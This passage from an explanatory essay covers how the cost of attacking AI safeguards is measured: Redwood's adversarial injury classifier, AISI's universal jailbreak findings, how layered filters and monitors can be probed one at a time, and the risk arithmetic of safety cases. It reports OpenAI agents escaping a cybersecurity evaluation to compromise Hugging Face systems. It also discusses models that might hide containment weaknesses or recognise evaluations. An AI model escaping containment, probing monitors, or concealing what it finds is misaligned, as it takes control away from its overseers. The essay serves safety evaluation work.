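Counting attempts raises a similar problem. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 10%, that is 65% after ten attempts and over 99% after 50. If instead half the attackers know a trick that works 20% of the time and the other half never succeed, the success rate on the first attempt is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success is only 45% after ten attempts and never exceeds 50%. A tester who measured only first attempts couldn't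 tell these situations apart.

The prize a bounty offers for a failure can differ greatly from the cost of the search. If a hundred people each spend 20 hours competing for one prize of $10,000, the company gets 2,000 hours of searching for $5 an hour. If the winner already knew the answer, the company may get almost no searching for its money. An unclaimed prize suggests that nobody who knew about it expected it to be worth the work of finding a failure. It is only weak evidence that a criminal who could earn a million dollars from the same failure wouldn't look for it, or that nobody has already found one and chosen not to report it.

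### Ziegler's injury classifier

Christiano proposed one of the first experiments to measure attack cost for a language system. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether adversarial training could make failures harder to find.

The system had to add one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt without introducing a new physical injury. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote candidate sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected any it classified as injurious. The system failed when the classifier accepted a sentence that introduced a new injury. Attackers could write any excerpt and any continuation, so there was no perturbation budget. People judged whether an injury had occurred, because no automatic rule could.

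The team trained a first classifier on about 166,000 labelled excerpts, then attacked it and added the failures to the training data. Contractors began by writing examples by hand while watching the classifier's score. GPT-3 then paraphrased the examples that worked. Finally, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The tool let them approach a failure gradually, as an attacker can with the version of M that returns a score.

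In the main comparison, the team gave each contractor a randomly chosen classifier every day, without revealing which one. The team divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of failures found, and other contractors confirmed the injuries. The full course of adversarial training doubled the time per failure. A smaller experiment also measured attacks without the tool. The table gives the average time to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

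| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool cancelled most of the gain from training, since a contractor who used it against the final classifier needed only slightly longer to find a failure than one who attacked the first classifier by hand. Christiano's plan for security amplification requires every step to multiply the difficulty of finding a failure, but here three rounds of attacks and retraining doubled it in total.

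The final classifier resisted most attacks written against earlier versions, so some failures had been fixed. The training did not introduce many new ones, since most attacks written against the final classifier also worked on the earlier versions.

The failure rate on ordinary text hardly changed. In a test set of 100,033 excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries, and each version of the classifier missed two or three of them. The rate was low largely because the cutoff was very cautious. The classifiers rejected any excerpt they rated more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury, and so discarded about a quarter of harmless excerpts. The team estimated that finding one failure of the first classifier by random sampling would cost about $10,000 in labelling, compared with about $8 using the tool. Attack cost and failure rate measured different things here, since training doubled the attack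 cost without measurably changing the failure rate.

### The team's reassessment

The lead author, Daniel Ziegler, soon wrote more critically about the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (posting as dmz, 2022). He said the team had fallen "well short" of its goal of a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and he regretted that the original announcement had been too positive.

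After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough to pass. The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as an indirect hint that somebody had been hurt the day before, because the team had asked them to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury. Their 26 minutes is therefore the time it took to find a mild failure, and nobody systematically measured how long it takes to find a blatant one.

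dmz also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of these particular attacks. Many contractors had found simple tactics and used them repeatedly, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. If the classifier had learned to distrust those tactics, contractors would need longer, but an attacker with a different style might not. More frequent retraining would have forced the contractors to look for new tactics.

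The classifier hadn't learned to recognise even these attacks well. When the team replaced the cautious cutoff with an ordinary 50% one, the classifier labelled more than 99% of held-out examples made with the tool as harmless, although most contained injuries. Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing" and that the team had probably made little progress against other kinds of attack.

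These results don't prove that adversarial training can't work, because the classifier was small and saw only a few thousand examples made with the tool. dmz thought that better choices, including rewarding contractors for blatant failures, might have produced a different result. The experiment is more useful as a lesson in measurement. The attack cost doubled under controlled conditions, with narrow confidence intervals, but the people who measured it still doubted that the system had become much more robust.

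### Ten minutes and seven hours

Official testers now measure how hard it is to attack commercial models. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) search for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. To count as successful, a jailbreak must extract answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

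Some of these systems had nevertheless become harder to break. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. An expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier system with a publicly known vulnerability. Breaking the later one took over seven hours and a new jailbreak. In between, several companies added safety training and models that monitor conversations, and put more effort into finding and fixing jailbreaks.

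If each figure describes a single search, luck could account for part of this fortyfold difference. Under the constant-rate model, the chance that one search takes at least r times as long as another on an equally secure system is 1/(1 + r), or about 2.4% for r = 40. The later system was therefore probably harder to break, but with 95% confidence the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to about 1,600. The methods are better evidence than the times, because a known trick worked on the earlier system, while the tester had to invent one for the later system.

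A universal jailbreak took seven hours, but getting a single harmful answer can take much less time. AISI found that even within one category of misuse, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The effort needed to break a model also varied widely between companies, and the same model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biological misuse. Open-weight models were particularly hard to protect, because anyone can easily remove their trained refusals and switch off additional monitoring. Their developers also can't patch copies that other people have downloaded.

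More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, AISI found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributed the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their safeguards. It is therefore risky to assume that a model's successor will be at least as hard to attack, even if the successor is more capable.

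AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar jailbreak. That is plausible, but a novice could use one that somebody else has published. The search can also be automated. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI introduced in February 2026, generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated attacks mostly require computation and queries, so expert hours are no longer a good measure of their difficulty.

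### Better searchers find more

The measured cost of attacking a system can fall without any change to the system, because people get better at finding failures. Counts of known software flaws are hard to interpret for the same reason, since they can rise either because software gets worse or because people get better at finding flaws.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the number of flaws found doubles in a year from 40,000 to 80,000, and that attackers exploit 1% of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws still rises from 400 to 800, and attackers may later exploit more of the newest flaws. The other flaws may go unexploited because they are of no use to an attacker or because their owners fix them first.

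AI systems have become much better at cybersecurity tasks. AISI estimated that the length of the tasks they could complete without help, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling about every eight months. In early 2023 they could complete tasks that take an expert under ten minutes, and by mid-2025 they could complete tasks that take more than an hour. On one simulated network, the models of that period still rarely completed the second and third of nine stages.

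OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

A lower bound from a failed search therefore goes out of date. If a red team's work supports a claim that finding a failure takes at least 100 hours, and searchers' productivity doubles every eight months, the same search would take about 35 hours after one year and 12.5 after two, even if the system didn't change. The eight-month rate is only an illustration, because task length is not the same as search speed. A sudden change, such as the release of a new attack tool, could reduce the search time much faster.

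Defenders can use better searchers too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. That advantage depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find. A software company can often remove a flaw by changing a few lines of code, but adding a jailbreak to a model's training data may teach the model to resist only that jailbreak and close variants, as dmz feared had happened with the injury classifier.

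### Turning attack cost into risk

To decide whether to release a model, a company has to estimate how much harm a given level of attack difficulty would prevent. Some companies want to present this reasoning as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument has to show what the hours a red team spent attacking the system imply about the people who might misuse it.

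Consider an invented example. Each year, N people try to break a model's safeguards, and each gives up after B hours. If the average time to find a jailbreak is m hours, the expected number who succeed is

> N · (1 − e^(−B/m))

Let N be 1,000 and B be five hours. If m is ten minutes, practically all the attackers succeed. If m is seven hours, about 510 succeed, and if m is 700 hours, about seven do. Multiplying the number of successful attackers by the chance that each then causes harm, and by the size of that harm, gives an estimate of the annual risk.

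This calculation assumes the attackers never communicate. With seven discoveries a year, the first would come after about seven weeks on average. If the finder posted the jailbreak online, everyone else could use it in minutes. If every finder did this, attempts were spread evenly over the year, and the company blocked each published jailbreak within two days, roughly five or six more people would succeed each time, or about 40 a year. Most of the successful attackers would then have copied a jailbreak, so the safety case would depend more on how fast the company responds than on whether m is 700 hours or 1,400.

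Layering defences can greatly increase the number of attempts an attacker needs, depending on what the attacker can see. Suppose a filter and a monitor each let through one attempt in a thousand, independently. If the service reveals which of them blocked an attempt, an attacker may be able to get past the filter in about 1,000 tries, keep what worked, and get past the monitor in another 1,000. If every blocked attempt looks the same, the attacker may need about a million tries. A red team that tested each layer separately could not tell whether the figure was about 2,000 or a million.

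The inputs to such a calculation are also uncertain. A red team can estimate m for its own members, but the company has to guess how many people will try and for how long. A successful red team provides an upper bound on the attack cost, but a safety case needs a lower bound for real attackers.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The same version of the framework introduced Safeguards Reports, which cover how OpenAI designs safeguards and checks that they work. An internal advisory group reviews these reports, judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether to deploy.

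The attacker in a safety case can also be the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. The incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

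OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for training, internal use and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI can therefore search for weaknesses using models about as capable as the one it has to contain. But a model that was trying to escape might deliberately not report a weakness it found.

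In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls its safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

### METR's doubts about a clean result

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It claims that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour without anyone noticing, partly because the company's own assessment looked for it. Not finding any, like a red team's failure to find a jailbreak, is informative only if the search would probably have succeeded had there been something to find.

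In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were strong. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

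The value of a clean result depends heavily on how likely the assessment is to catch a dangerous model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned before it is assessed, and safe models always pass. If the assessment catches dangerous models 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 1.1%. If it catches them 20% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 8.2%.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their doubt is therefore a judgement about the evidence Anthropic presented, and they did not measure how often Anthropic's methods miss a problem. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions.

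One way to measure how often assessors miss problems is to plant some and count how many they find. Feng and Stiller could calculate how often a small audit misses a leak because they had planted the secrets themselves and run every permitted prompt. A company could train models to misbehave in known ways and give them to auditors who don't know what to look for. The detection rate would apply to problems like the planted ones, but real misalignment may be harder to detect, and Anthropic lists that possibility among the limitations of its report. Another limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, extra hours of testing add little evidence about how they behave elsewhere.
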